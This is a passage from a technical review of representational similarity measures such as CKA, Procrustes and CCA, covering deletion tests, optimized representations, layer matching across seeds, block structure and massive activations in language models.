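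By the deletion formula, linear CKA can only fall as more components are deleted, so a positive correlation is odd because it would require the probe to regain accuracy as it lost information. Rounding error may partly explain the result. In a layer with 1,000 components and an exponent of 1, linear CKA falls only from 0.9999 to 0.9993 over the whole bottom-deletion test, and it would change far less with a steeper spectrum.

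The test doesn't measure how small these movements are, because Pearson correlation ignores scale. A score that fell from 0.9999 to 0.9993 in perfect step with probe accuracy would get a −1, the same as one that fell from 1 to 0. Anyone reading only the first score would still conclude that nothing had happened. Ding and colleagues' threshold at least compares the size of the change with a reference value.

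LRSC-CKA's extra sensitivity to bottom deletion in this example comes from its moving cutoff, so its flatter weights may not be why it does better. In the 1,000-component layer, the 80 percent cutoff keeps the first 224 components, while bottom deletion removes only components ranked below 300, which were never in the comparison. The score changes because deletion reduces the layer's total variance, so the number of components needed to reach 80 percent of what is left falls from 187 at the start of the test to 86 at the end. In the noiseless form, this lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.62. If the cutoff had stayed at a fixed number of components, such as 200, LRSC-CKA would have been 1 throughout. The extra sensitivity may be useful, but it reflects only the change in total variance and doesn't show which patterns disappeared.

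### Deleting from the top and adding noise to the tail

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) deleted the largest components first, whereas the BERT and ResNet experiments started with the smallest. It used synthetic data with eigenvalues proportional to $i^{-2}$. The paper mainly studies the agreement between random halves of a layer's units, but its deletion results are a clean test of the algebra.

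| Leading components deleted | Linear CKA, measured | Linear CKA, from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.273 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 0.136 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.016 |

The same formula gives a CKA of 0.96 if every component except the first is deleted. With this spectrum, deleting one component can make a layer look unrelated to the original, even though deleting all the others leaves CKA close to 1.

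Raju's Procrustes scores after deleting one, two and three components are 0.389, 0.238 and 0.170. These match the retained share of the variance, but NBS is the square root of that share, or about 0.63 after one deletion, so the column seems to report the square of NBS. This affects the paper's claim that Procrustes, like CKA, falls below 0.5 once the first component is deleted, because NBS stays above 0.5.

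Raju deleted components, and Cloos and colleagues replaced single components, but neither used a probe. Their experiments therefore confirm how much the similarity scores change but don't show whether that is the right amount.

Raju's companion test left the first 34 components, which held 90 percent of the variance, unchanged and added noise to the other 478. It used 2,000 inputs, 512 units and eigenvalues proportional to $i^{-1.5}$, an exponent close to the one Paquette and colleagues measured in the last layers of small image networks. Linear CKA stayed above 0.999 at noise scales up to 0.01, fell below 0.95 at a scale of 0.2, and approached zero at scales of 1 and above. A rank correlation between the two tables of distances, a form of RSA, fell below 0.95 at a scale of 0.1.

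These scales are hard to interpret without knowing how large the activations were, so we restate the test in terms of variance. Suppose the noise adds 1 percent of the first component's variance to each of the 478 tail directions. If the first component's variance is 1, the noise has a total variance of 4.8, nearly twice the original layer's 2.5. But the noise's squared eigenvalues sum to only about 0.06, compared with 1.2 for the original layer, so linear CKA would still be about 0.98. Noise can therefore make up most of a layer's variance and barely affect CKA if it is spread over enough directions.

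*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a limit to this tolerance. When strong noise fills many more dimensions than there are inputs, the noisy layer's Gram matrix approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and CKA with the clean layer falls to about $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}/n}$, where PR is the clean layer's participation ratio and $n$ is the number of inputs. For a participation ratio of 34 and 2,000 inputs, that is 0.13, even though the noisy layer still contains all of the clean one.

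### Probes and the network itself

Ding and colleagues deleted components from recorded activations and never ran BERT with the reduced layer. BERT also had not been trained to classify sentiment. The fall in accuracy from 80 to 63 percent measures how much worse a new linear classifier did at this one task without the deleted components. The fall could be smaller or larger for another task, and it doesn't show whether BERT used those components.

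Some networks don't need most of their components. *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) projected the representations of three image classifiers onto just enough components to keep 95 percent of the variance, which took 14 to 16. Accuracy changed by at most 0.06 percentage points. CKA's small response to this deletion would therefore reflect the networks' accuracy on that task better than a large response from another measure.

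*Feature Space Saturation during Training* (2020) applied projections after every hidden layer of VGG-style networks on CIFAR-10 simultaneously, so later layers received input that earlier projections had already reduced. Projecting onto the leading components preserved accuracy better than projecting onto the same number of random directions. Keeping 99.9 percent of the variance raised accuracy by 0.17 percent.

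The language model GPT-2 behaves very differently from the image classifiers. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) reports that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions hold 90 percent of the variance after the third block. Keeping only eight dimensions, which hold about 95 percent of the variance, gives a perplexity of 3,441, so the model can no longer predict text. Yet for a spectrum like this, the deletion formula puts linear CKA between the full and reduced layers above 0.999. That score would be badly misleading for GPT-2, though it would be appropriate for the image classifiers, and the activations alone are not enough to tell the two cases apart.

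A more direct approach is to damage the network and measure how its performance changes. Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, ablated groups of units and compared the change in each similarity score with the change in network performance and with the change in what a linear decoder could read from the layer. Every measure they tested matched the change in decoder results more closely than the change in network performance. Procrustes and CKA did better on average than regularized forms of CCA, but their advantage was smaller for network performance.

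## Experiments that build representations to reach a chosen score

Deletion experiments make a known change to a layer and measure how far the similarity score falls. The reverse design uses an optimizer to find a representation that reaches a chosen score, then checks what it has in common with the original. If a representation can reach a CKA of 0.98 while lacking something important in the original, a CKA of 0.98 between two real networks isn't enough to show that both have it.

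### Random data fitted to monkey recordings

Cloos and colleagues used electrode recordings from five studies of monkeys as targets. In two of the studies, monkeys watched moving colored dots and judged either the color or the motion, depending on a cue. The recordings came from the prefrontal cortex in one of these studies and from the frontal eye field, an area that helps direct gaze, in the other. In the remaining three studies, the recordings came from the motor cortex during reaching and from visual areas while monkeys looked at objects or textures.

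For each target $X$, they filled a matrix $Y$ of the same shape with random numbers, then adjusted its entries by gradient descent to raise its similarity score with $X$. They did this separately for CKA, angular Procrustes (rescaled so that 1 means identical) and linear regression. During the optimization, they measured how much of each principal component of $X$ a regression on $Y$ predicted, and how accurately a linear classifier decoded a task variable, such as the cue, from $Y$.

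The largest component appeared in $Y$ first, at the lowest score, and the smaller ones appeared at higher scores that depended on the measure. In a test with only two components of equal variance, both appeared together under every measure. When the second component was made smaller, it appeared only near the top of the scale under CKA and regression, but at a much lower score under angular Procrustes. The recordings gave the same result. In the prefrontal data, a component with about 1 percent of the variance appeared at a much lower score under angular Procrustes than under CKA.

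Cloos and colleagues then replaced the recordings with random Gaussian data that had the same variance along each component. $Y$ acquired each component at nearly the same score as it had with the recordings. These scores therefore depend mainly on the eigenspectrum, not on what the neurons encode, so a layer's spectrum is enough to estimate which components a representation with a given score is likely to capture.

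No single threshold for a good score applied across measures and datasets. Cloos and colleagues looked for the score at which the classifier's accuracy above chance reached 90 percent of its value on the recording itself. For the prefrontal data, this score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes, it was about 0.5 for the prefrontal data but more than 0.8 for the frontal eye field.

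CKA did worst on the frontal eye field. Even as CKA approached 1, the classifier decoded the cue less accurately from $Y$ than from the recording. Decoding the cue requires several components, and CKA can come close to 1 even when $Y$ lacks the smaller ones.

Unregularized regression had the same problem, partly because its score starts high. The frontal eye field matrix has 462 rows and 278 columns. After centering, 278 random columns are expected to predict 278/461, or 60 percent, of the variance in $X$ before any optimization.

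In some cases, the classifier did better on $Y$ than on the recording. Cloos and colleagues suspected that $Y$ was a cleaned-up version of the data, but deleting low-variance components from the prefrontal recording didn't raise accuracy as much. They don't explain why the classifier did better on $Y$.

### Separating the optimizer from the measure

Cloos and colleagues acknowledge that the order in which $Y$ acquires components depends on the optimization method as well as the measure. For the numerator of CKA, $\|X^TY\|_F^2$, the gradient with respect to $Y$ is $2XX^TY$. The part of $Y$ that follows pattern $u_i$ therefore grows at a rate proportional to $\lambda_i$ times its current size, and the largest component outgrows the others. For the numerator of NBS, the gradient is $XQ$, where $Q$ is the best rotation. It moves $Y$ straight towards a rotated copy of $X$, which already contains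 the smaller components in the right proportions. The denominators change these rates. Adam, the variant of gradient descent that Cloos and colleagues used, also changes them because it rescales the step for each entry.

A different calculation does not use the path. If $Y$ contains nothing of pattern $u_k$, the highest score it can reach is the score of $X$ with component $k$ deleted, because deletion projects $X$ onto everything else. If $Y$ scores higher, it must contain at least part of the pattern. The table gives these limits for a layer with 1,000 components and an exponent of 1. Angular CKA is the arccosine of CKA, rescaled in the same way as angular Procrustes.

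| Component missing from $Y$ | Highest CKA | Highest angular CKA | Highest angular Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.99997 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

Much of the gap between CKA and angular Procrustes comes from the arccosine. For component 10, putting CKA on the angular scale lowers the limit from 0.997 to 0.95, and switching to angular Procrustes lowers it only a little further, to 0.93. The rest of the gap comes from a difference between the measures themselves. That difference reverses for the first component, which a representation can lack entirely and still score 0.76 on angular Procrustes.

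These results show what representations can have a given score, but not which ones are typical of trained networks. No network computed the numbers in $Y$ from any input, and training may never produce anything like them.

### Does a high score on one measure guarantee a high score on another?

Cloos and colleagues also optimized two scores at once. For each pair of target values on a grid, they adjusted $Y$ to bring both scores as close as possible to their targets, which mapped the pairs that were reachable. For the frontal eye field recording, a high angular Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, but CKA could be high without a high Procrustes score.

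They report the first half of this finding only for that dataset, and it does not hold in general. Suppose $Y$ is a copy of $X$ plus one new direction that holds a share $f$ of the total variance. Then

$$\mathrm{NBS}=\sqrt{1-f},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\mathrm{PR}\,f^2/(1-f)^2}},$$

where PR is the participation ratio of $X$. An angular Procrustes score of 0.9 corresponds to $f$ of about 2.4 percent. CKA is then 0.999 if the participation ratio is 2.5, and 0.99 if it is 34. If $X$ has 1,000 components of equal variance, CKA is only 0.78. A single new direction makes little difference next to a few dominant components, but it stands out against a flat spectrum.

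For any fixed $X$, CKA must approach 1 as the Procrustes score approaches 1. If both matrices are scaled to Frobenius norm 1 and $\delta$ is the distance between them after the best rotation, their Gram matrices differ by at most $2\delta$. The Gram matrix of $X$ has norm $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, and the sine of that angle is at most $2\delta\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$.

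The second half of the finding seems to conflict with a lemma that a CKA close enough to 1 implies a small Procrustes error. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) show this in *Contravariance Theory*, a paper on why networks that solve hard tasks should come to resemble each other and the brain. Harvey and colleagues derived bounds in 2024 that relate the Procrustes distance to the distance between Gram matrices.

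The proof has three steps. Write $K_X$ and $K_Y$ for the Gram matrices, scale $X$ so that they have the same Frobenius norm, and let $c$ be the CKA. Then

$$\min_Q\|Y-XQ\|_F^2\;\le\;\|K_Y-K_X\|_*\;\le\;\sqrt r\,\|K_Y-K_X\|_F\;=\;\sqrt{2r(1-c)}\,\|K_Y\|_F .$$

The first step is the Powers–Størmer inequality, which relates the distance between two matrices to the distance between their square roots. The second uses the fact that the difference has only $r$ nonzero eigenvalues, where $r$ is at most the sum of the two widths. The third follows from the definition of a cosine.

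Dividing by the total variance of $Y$ makes the role of dimension clearer. Since $\|K_Y\|_F=\|Y\|_F^2/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_Y}$, the lemma implies

$$\mathrm{NBS}^2\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\frac{2r(1-c)}{\mathrm{PR}_Y}}.$$

This guarantees nothing until $1-c$ falls below $\mathrm{PR}_Y/2r$. For two layers with 1,000 units and an exponent of 1, $r$ can be 2,000 and the participation ratio is about 34, so the guarantee begins at a CKA of about 0.991. Guaranteeing a Procrustes error of at most a tenth of the variance requires a CKA of 0.9999. At an exponent of 2, the guarantee begins at 0.9994. If a layer is widened and the new directions have little variance, $r$ rises but the participation ratio hardly changes, so CKA has to be even closer to 1.

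The two results are therefore compatible. In the frontal eye field data, $r$ is at most 461, so the lemma would be informative at a CKA of 0.9 only if the participation ratio were above 92. A tighter proof would not fully close the gap, because two layers with 1,000 components and an exponent of 1 that share only their first 66 patterns have a CKA of 0.991, an NBS of 0.64 and an angular Procrustes score of 0.44.

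In the lemma, the Procrustes error shrinks as the fourth root of $1-c$. Yamins and Nayebi show that it shrinks faster, as the square root, if the ranks are fixed and all nonzero eigenvalues stay above some minimum. A long power-law tail makes that minimum very small, so the faster rate helps little. The fourth-root rate occurs when a new direction with a small variance $v$ is added, because this lowers CKA by an amount proportional to $v^2$ but raises the squared Procrustes error in proportion to $v$.

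A low CKA tells us even less. Yamins and Nayebi construct two layers from the same two features. One layer has $M$ copies of the first feature and one of the second, and the other layer has the reverse. Dividing the outgoing weights among the copies makes both networks compute the same function. Their CKA is

$$\frac{2M}{M^2+1},$$

which is 0.22 for nine copies, the same as for networks A and B in the four-photograph example, and 0.02 for a hundred. NBS also falls, to 0.60 and 0.20. Yamins and Nayebi prove that a version of CKA that gives each distinct feature one equal vote would be 1 for such pairs, but using it requires knowing which units carry the same feature.

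### Moving some of the inputs

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, lowered CKA by a simpler change. They copied a layer's activations and moved some of the inputs a distance $c$ in one direction, leaving a set $S$ where it was. If $S$ is a fraction $\rho$ of the inputs, then as $c$ grows,

$$\mathrm{CKA}\;\to\;\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\frac{\|\bar x_S\|^2}{\mathbb E\|x\|^2}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}},$$

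where $\bar x_S$ is the average activation over $S$ and $\mathbb E\|x\|^2$ is the average squared length of an activation vector. The move creates a component whose pattern over inputs is simply "moved or not moved". Once this component dominates the variance of the copy, CKA measures only how strongly the original layer follows the same pattern.

The shift doesn't change the next layer's output if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of the shift. Davari and colleagues also prove that two linearly separable groups can move apart without changing the boundary between them or its margin, the empty space on either side.

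They tested this with 20,000 points drawn from two separate cubes in 1,000 dimensions. Moving one cube in a random direction quickly brought CKA below 0.2, and the formula gives a limit of 0.11. RBF CKA fell too, except at a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median distance. However, the cubes have a nearly flat spectrum, with a participation ratio of about 990, so a single new direction lowers CKA especially quickly.

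Procrustes is also sensitive to this change. The same reasoning shows that NBS tends to the square root of $\mathrm{CKA}/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, which is 0.06 for the cubes. Mean CCA hardly changes, because the move leaves activations along every perpendicular direction unchanged, so at least 999 of the 1,000 canonical correlations remain 1.

Davari and colleagues repeated the test with the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10. They moved a whole class without crossing a linear classifier's boundaries, and CKA fell towards 0 although the classifier was still more than 90 percent accurate on both versions. Moving a single image out of 10,000 also lowered CKA, but only at very large distances. In a 1,000-component layer with an exponent of 1, halving CKA would require moving one image more than 50 times the typical distance from the center. Moving a tenth of the images less than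 twice the typical distance would have the same effect, if the layer's activations did not already vary in that direction and those images were not already separated from the rest.

CKA falls because it compares inner products, and the distances between the classes have changed even though the classes remain equally easy to separate. Whether this is a fault depends on the question being asked. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) repeats this kind of test with a score based on latent functional maps, which relate functions defined on one representation to functions on the other. After an initial drop, that score stayed at about 0.78 while CKA kept falling. This stability makes the score more useful for questions about separability than for questions about distances.

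### Networks with CKA scores made to order

Davari and colleagues also changed the scores by retraining a working network, which partly answers the objection that optimized data are not networks. They started with a convolutional network that had 85.9 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained it for 30 more epochs (passes through the training data) to match its original outputs while producing a different CKA map, the table of CKA scores between every pair of its layers.

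| Target for the CKA map | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers similar | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers similar | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4% | 84.3% |

Researchers made a network's map of CKA scores between its layers resemble a Christmas tree or a goblin while keeping the network's accuracy above 85 percent. They also made the maps of ResNet-34 networks two to five times the usual width match the map of the ordinary network, and accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

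When Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network whose layers had all become similar, part of one class had moved far away from everything else. This is the same kind of shift as in their theorem, although they had not specified how the optimizer should change the scores.

The experiment shows that networks with very different CKA maps can have almost the same accuracy. But accuracy on ordinary test images is a coarse measure of behavior. These networks could still differ on harder examples, as Ding and colleagues' BERT models did, despite performing alike on ordinary data. The training objective also rewarded the shifts in CKA directly, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces them. Davari and colleagues say that the problematic changes may never arise in many applications, and they urge the most caution when the training procedure is unknown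 or uncontrolled.

They also found misleadingly high scores without optimizing for them. The early layers of a normally trained network had fairly high CKA with the early layers of two other networks, one untrained and one trained on random labels. The three networks had visibly different filters, and linear probes showed that their features were not equally useful.

### Hiding a shared solution under noise

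Training could also lower a network's similarity score without changing its solution, if the objective penalized similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* considers this problem in recurrent networks, which process inputs over time. The goal was to make networks solve a task in a new way by penalizing their similarity to an earlier network. If the penalty used CKA, a network could instead keep the old solution and add irrelevant activity in other dimensions.

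The paper models this activity as strong independent noise, which gives the limit of $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}/n}$ described earlier, the cosine between the clean layer's Gram matrix and the identity matrix. If the shared solution occupies $k$ dimensions, this limit is at most $\sqrt{k/n}$. In the earlier example, where CKA falls to 0.13, the limit for NBS is about 0.51, because the noise resembles a long flat tail and NBS gives more weight than CKA to the tail of the clean layer. NBS also tends to 0 as the number of inputs grows.

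The paper states that RSA falls to order $1/n$, but its formula, the uncentered cosine between tables of squared distances, does not. Strong noise makes all distances in the noisy layer nearly equal, so the cosine approaches the mean squared distance in the clean layer divided by the root mean square of those squared distances. For Gaussian activations with a participation ratio of 34, this is 0.97 for any number of inputs. With centering, RSA is the same as CKA and does fall.

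Linear regression gives different scores depending on which layer is used to predict the other. The clean layer can predict only about $k/n$ of the variance in the noisy layer, but the noisy layer predicts the clean one perfectly because it still contains all of the clean layer's activity. The experiments therefore penalized how well the new network could predict the old one. In a memory task, standard networks held an angle as a steady state, while a network trained with this penalty held it in rotating activity. The penalized network was more accurate than the standard networks when noise was strong and the memory period was long, but less accurate when the memory period was short.

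## Comparisons of separately trained networks and of layers

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proposed a sanity check for similarity measures that uses networks differing only in their random starting weights. If training leads two such networks to similar solutions, the fifth layer of one should resemble the fifth layer of the other more than it resembles the third or the eighth. They trained ten copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For each layer, they found the most similar layer in every other copy and counted how often it was the layer in the same position.

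### Matching layers across seeds

| Measure | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4% |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6% |
| SVCCA at 99%, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA at 99%, squared correlations | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression (squared PWCCA) | 45.4% |
| Numerator of linear CKA alone | 22.2% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 80.6% |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 99.1% |
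| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 99.3% |

The test excluded the output layer, leaving nine candidates, so random guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. PWCCA did no better. A measure that always picked the same layer would also be right exactly 11.1 percent of the time.

Measures that give more weight to high-variance patterns generally match more layers correctly. CCA doesn't weight patterns by variance, and it does about as well as guessing or worse. Linear regression weights each pattern by its variance in one layer and matches nearly half the layers correctly, while CKA uses the variance in both layers and matches almost all of them. Weighting doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the numerator of CKA uses the same weights and matches only 22.2 percent. Without the denominator, a layer with large activations gets a high score against every layer.

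CCA and regression have a similar problem with width. Counting each image position separately, the first two layers of this network have 16,384 units each, and the last three have 2,304 or fewer. With 50,000 images, a regression on 16,384 unrelated patterns predicts about a third of the variance of any target, which inflates the wide early layers' similarity to every other layer. SVCCA reduces the number of directions but still favors layers that keep many components. Kornblith and colleagues tried a range of SVCCA thresholds, and none revealed the layer structure.

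The test depends only on which layer scores highest. A measure passes even if the correct layer scores just 0.001 above the next, so passing doesn't show what a score of 0.9 means. By contrast, the seed baseline that Ding and colleagues used for deletions depends on the size of the scores.

Kornblith and colleagues then used CKA to compare networks of different designs. When they made a network deeper, the added layers seemed to fit between the original ones. Wider networks resembled each other more, which fits the broader claim that large models converge on one representation. As width increased, CKA approached 1 first in the early layers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different later ones.

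### The same test on Transformers

The gap between the measures largely disappears in Transformers. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten encoders (the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence) to translate English into German, and compared their activations on 75,804 tokens. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, which alternate between attention, where tokens exchange information, and feed-forward layers. A sublayer normalizes its input, multiplies each unit by a learned factor, applies attention or the feed-forward layer, and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that passes through the whole network. The table gives the percentage of correct matches after each of these four steps; chance level is 8.3 percent.

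| Measure | Normalized | Rescaled | Attention or feed-forward | Added to residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |
| Mean squared CCA | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| PWCCA | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| SVCCA, squared | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| Linear regression | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |

All the sublayers have the same width, so width gives none of them an advantage. Mean squared CCA outperforms linear CKA at three of the four points. Since CCA weights the smallest component as much as the largest, it could hardly do this well if the lower components were mostly noise that differed from seed to seed. CCA's failure on the convolutional networks is therefore weak evidence that low-variance components are noise in general.

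The rescaling step provides better evidence that variance carries information. It changes only the relative sizes of the units, which CCA ignores, so the CCA results stay the same, while linear CKA improves from 78.6 to 95.6 percent. The learned factors must therefore be fairly consistent across seeds and differ between sublayers. Kornblith and colleagues also saw attention and feed-forward sublayers alternate in the CKA scores after this step, a pattern the other measures missed.

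The two linear measures that weight by variance do worst in the residual stream. This may be because most sublayers share a few high-variance directions, which would make all the sublayers look alike. Kornblith and colleagues did not test that explanation, but later work on language models found such directions.

### Where two networks agree

To see which components produce a high CKA, Kornblith and colleagues took each pattern $u_i$ from one network and multiplied it by the Gram matrix of another. The network's own Gram matrix only stretches the pattern, since $XX^Tu_i=n\lambda_iu_i$. If the other network's matrix stretches it by a similar amount and hardly turns it, the two networks treat that pattern alike. The part of the result that still points along $u_i$ is

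$$u_i^TYY^Tu_i=n\sum_j\mu_jM_{ij}.$$

Multiplying this by $\lambda_i$ and adding up over all patterns gives the numerator of CKA, up to a factor of $n$.

The two Gram matrices had similar effects only for the largest patterns, which were far fewer than the layer's dimensions. In the last hidden layer, which has 64 units, about ten patterns matched, and CIFAR-10 has ten classes.

This supports weighting by variance. If two 64-unit layers shared ten patterns and nothing else, mean squared CCA would be about 0.16, because most of the directions it averages would not match. CKA gives more weight to high-variance directions, which is where the layers agree. A CKA close to 1 between two such layers may therefore reflect only ten directions, with the other 54 having little effect on the score.

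Separately trained networks can agree about differences between images of the same class, although the number ten suggests that they agree only about which class an image belongs to. When Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately within each class, the scores resembled those for all images together. They used a much wider network, so the result may not hold for other networks.

The analysis can also miss agreement in small patterns. Suppose a pattern of one network has an overlap of 0.99 with a minor pattern of the other and 0.01 with its leading pattern, which has 1,000 times the variance. Multiplying by the second Gram matrix magnifies the 0.01 so much that the result points almost entirely along the leading pattern. Its cosine with the original pattern is only 0.11, so a near-perfect match would look like a failure to match. The analysis is sound for the largest patterns, but it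 doesn't establish that the small ones differ.

### Long runs of similar layers

CKA can also compare layers within one network. Kornblith and colleagues made a network deeper by repeating its layers up to eight times. In the deepest version, more than half the layers were very similar to the last one, and linear probes stopped improving less than halfway through the network. Its accuracy was 91.3 percent, compared with 93.9 percent for the original network.

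Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found a similar pattern in ResNets that performed well. They computed CKA between every pair of layers and plotted the scores as a heatmap. In wide or deep networks, the heatmap had a large bright square where a run of layers had nearly identical scores. They called this the block structure. It appeared in every training run, though its size and position varied, and it also appeared in networks without residual connections. Smaller networks developed it when they had less training data, so it depends on a network's capacity relative to the size of its dataset.

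Inside the block, one principal component held most of the variance, and it was nearly the same in every layer. Removing it before computing CKA made the block almost disappear. The eigenvector form of CKA shows why one component can matter this much. Suppose the first component of a layer holds 70 percent of the variance, and the other 999 share the rest in proportion to $1/i$. The first component then has 99.7 percent of the weight in CKA, so two layers that share only that component would score 0.997, compared with 0.70 on NBS.

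The high scores did reflect some redundancy. Linear probes improved little from one layer to the next inside the block structure, and Nguyen and colleagues could delete residual blocks from the middle stage of the network with little loss of accuracy. Similar deletions reduced accuracy more in networks without the block structure. But the layers weren't simply copying their input, since their ReLU units switched on and off about as often as those elsewhere.

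Layers outside the block were similar to the corresponding layers of networks trained from other seeds, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. CKA is thus very high among dozens of layers within one network, but very low between those layers and the corresponding layers of an equally accurate network.

### The images behind the dominant component

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022), the same three researchers traced the dominant component to a small group of images, whose projections onto it were orders of magnitude larger than the median. These dominant images all had blue backgrounds for one ResNet-164 and white backgrounds for another with a different seed. For one network trained on Patch Camelyon, a collection of tissue images, they tended to have clear pink backgrounds.

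To check that color was responsible, they filled a whole image with the color of a dominant image's top left pixel. The solid blue images activated the first network even more strongly than the originals, while solid white ones had much less effect, and the pattern was reversed in the second network.

Leaving out the most dominant 10 percent of the test images removed the block structure in all three ResNet-164 runs examined. In one run, leaving out 1 percent was enough. The networks were unchanged, so 100 of the 10,000 test images can determine whether a heatmap shows a block. The linear kernel produced particularly strong blocks, but blocks also appeared with RBF and cosine kernels and disappeared when the same images were left out.

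Some simple algebra shows why the blocks don't match across seeds. Suppose that in each of two networks the dominant component separates a tenth of the images from the rest, and the two tenths don't overlap. The correlation between the two patterns is $-f/(1-f)$ with $f=0.1$, so their overlap is only 0.012. If these components hold 70 percent of the variance and the networks agree perfectly about everything else, the scores are:

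| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.02 |
| NBS | 0.38 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.999 |

Davari and colleagues produced this kind of shift by design. In wide and deep ResNets, it arises from ordinary training.

The block formed early in training. In a ResNet-110 trained for 300 epochs, the heatmap changed little after epoch 20, but the dominant images kept changing until much later. A heatmap can therefore stay nearly the same while the representations it compares are still changing.

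Nguyen and colleagues could also prevent the block structure by penalizing any first component that held more than 20 percent of a layer's variance. The penalty didn't reduce accuracy, and slightly raised it on CIFAR-100 and on small training sets. Randomly altering the colors of training images also weakened the block structure. Several of the training methods that weakened it, including the penalty, made representations more similar across seeds. The dominant component therefore isn't necessary for good performance, though they caution that changes to training may affect accuracy for other reasons. Their experiments used large networks on fairly small datasets, and they left language models to future work.

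### Huge coordinates and cosine similarity

In language models, the dominant directions often line up with single coordinates of the residual stream, also called dimensions. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured how these coordinates affect cosine similarity, the inner product of two activation vectors divided by the product of their lengths. They drew random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and split the average cosine into contributions from each of the 768 coordinates. They then removed the coordinates that contributed most and measured how much of the variation in the original cosines the new cosines explained.

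| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from largest coordinate | Variation explained after removing one | After removing three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 12% | 15% |

In BERT's eleventh layer, one of the 768 coordinates almost entirely determines which pairs of tokens count as similar. Word2Vec, an older model that gives each word a single fixed vector, had no such coordinate.

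Large coordinates distort cosine similarity more than CKA because cosine similarity doesn't include centering. A coordinate that equals 180 for every token pushes all cosines towards 1, but centering removes it completely. Timkey and van Schijndel found that subtracting the mean alone gave a substantial improvement in most models. The exceptions were the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also vary a great deal between tokens. Such coordinates can distort CKA too, because centering doesn't remove their variation.

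The measure of improvement was how well the cosines agreed with human ratings of word similarity. The most reliable correction was standardization, which subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Earlier work had found that the last layers of these models agreed poorly with human ratings. After standardization, the last layers did about as well as the middle layers or better, so they already contained the information.

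Setting a dominant coordinate to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the model's predictions. However, *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that last-layer coordinates that are extreme for most inputs help models predict frequent words. Other coordinates can outweigh them when a rarer word is needed.

### Spikes at the first token

Some coordinates are very large at only a few tokens. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call an activation massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, two coordinates reach magnitudes of roughly 2,600 and 1,500 at the first token and at the first period or line break, while the median is 0.2. These massive activations appear abruptly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30. In the models that Sun and colleagues checked,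 the coordinates with massive activations didn't overlap with those that are large at many tokens.

A rough calculation shows that such rare spikes can hold most of the variance. Suppose one token in 4,096 is a first token, and each of the model's roughly 4,000 other coordinates has a variance of 0.1. The pattern "first token or not" then has a variance of about 2,260, and the other coordinates add about 400 in total. One component would hold 85 percent of the variance and at least 97 percent of the weight in CKA. Two models with spikes like these would have a CKA of at least 0.97 even if they had nothing else in common.

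Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a general version for the tokens of a single sequence. Let $x_0$ be the activation vector of the first token, $M$ its squared length, and $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Multiplying the uncentered activation matrix by the unit vector along $x_0$ gives a vector of squared length $M+\alpha R$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1 and measures how closely the other tokens line up with the first. No unit vector can give more than the square of the largest singular value, so

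$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R.$$

If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as the others in a sequence of 1,000 tokens, the first direction holds at least 91 percent of the total squared length. Centering changes little, because the mean contains only a thousandth of that token's vector.

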